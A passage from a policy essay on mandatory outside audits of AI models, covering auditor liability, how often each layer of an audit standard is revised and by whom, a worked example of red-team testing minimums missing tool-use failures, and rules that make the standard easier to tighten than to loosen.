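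Fear of lawsuits may shrink the supply of auditors further. An auditor usually has much less money than the company it audits, and may refuse to audit the riskiest models if the company can sue over an honest but damaging report. The law could protect auditors who act in good faith and follow the standard, but it should not protect careless ones, because the threat of a penalty gives auditors a reason to be thorough.

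### Revising the text

Different parts of the requirement go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly an audit's findings lose their value. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about systems such as access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. The ratings were written for companies' internal audits, but they are also a sensible guide to revising rules for outside auditors.

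| Part of the layered draft | When to revise it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and consequence | Every few years | The legislature or regulator |
| Access, independence and report format | Yearly | The oversight body's board, with the regulator's approval |
| Minimum testing | Yearly, and after a serious incident or a model with a new kind of ability | The oversight body's technical staff, with a board vote at the next yearly review |
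| Test prompts | Every audit | The auditor |

Suppose a standard requires at least 500 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and in March a developer releases a model that can operate external computers for hours at a time. The auditor makes 500 attempts, nearly all in conversation, and finds no failures. It also runs 60 longer tasks with the new tools, and the safeguards fail in nine. The auditor could easily meet the minimum without testing much of what was new.

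The revision could then go as follows:

1. The auditor reports the problem to the oversight body within a week. Developers, regulators and outside researchers can also report problems, and the body must answer each report publicly within 30 days.
2. The technical staff check whether the current text would have caught the failures if the auditor had done only the minimum.
3. If not, they draft a change, such as at least 200 attempts using the tools, and try it on the records of earlier audits. This shows what it would have found and how much work it would have added.
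4. The change applies to every release from a stated date. At its next yearly review, the board votes to keep, amend or remove it, and publishes its reasons.

The outcome clause does not change, because it already covers the new tools. Under the rigid draft, somebody would have to write and approve a new annex, and until then developers could keep passing audits under the old one.

Urgent changes should be able to tighten the requirement but not loosen it. Otherwise a developer that expected to fail an audit in May could ask in April for an urgent change to weaken the requirement. A proposal to loosen the text should wait for the yearly review, with a public notice that states who asked for it and what evidence they gave. Before the vote, the two-team trial described earlier could show what the looser version misses.

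Because this rule makes the standard easier to tighten than to loosen, the standard will slowly fill up with tests that no longer find anything. The board should therefore publish each year how many failures the tests under each minimum exposed and how many hours they took. An automatic expiry date would be a worse solution, because developers could weaken the requirement of at least 500 attempts by delaying the vote to renew it. The existing minimum should stay in force until the board replaces it.

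Developers should be able to comment on every proposal, since they may know that a test is impractical or would expose something dangerous, but they should have no vote. The body should publish their comments with only the sensitive details removed. Board and technical staff should have to report job talks with developers, as auditors would.

Developers can weaken a requirement without changing its text if they control a document it refers to, such as the safety framework in an Illinois audit. The layered draft avoids this by defining "serious help" itself. If a standard must rely on the framework, the auditor should judge each release by the version in force on the day of the decision and report every later change that would have altered the result.
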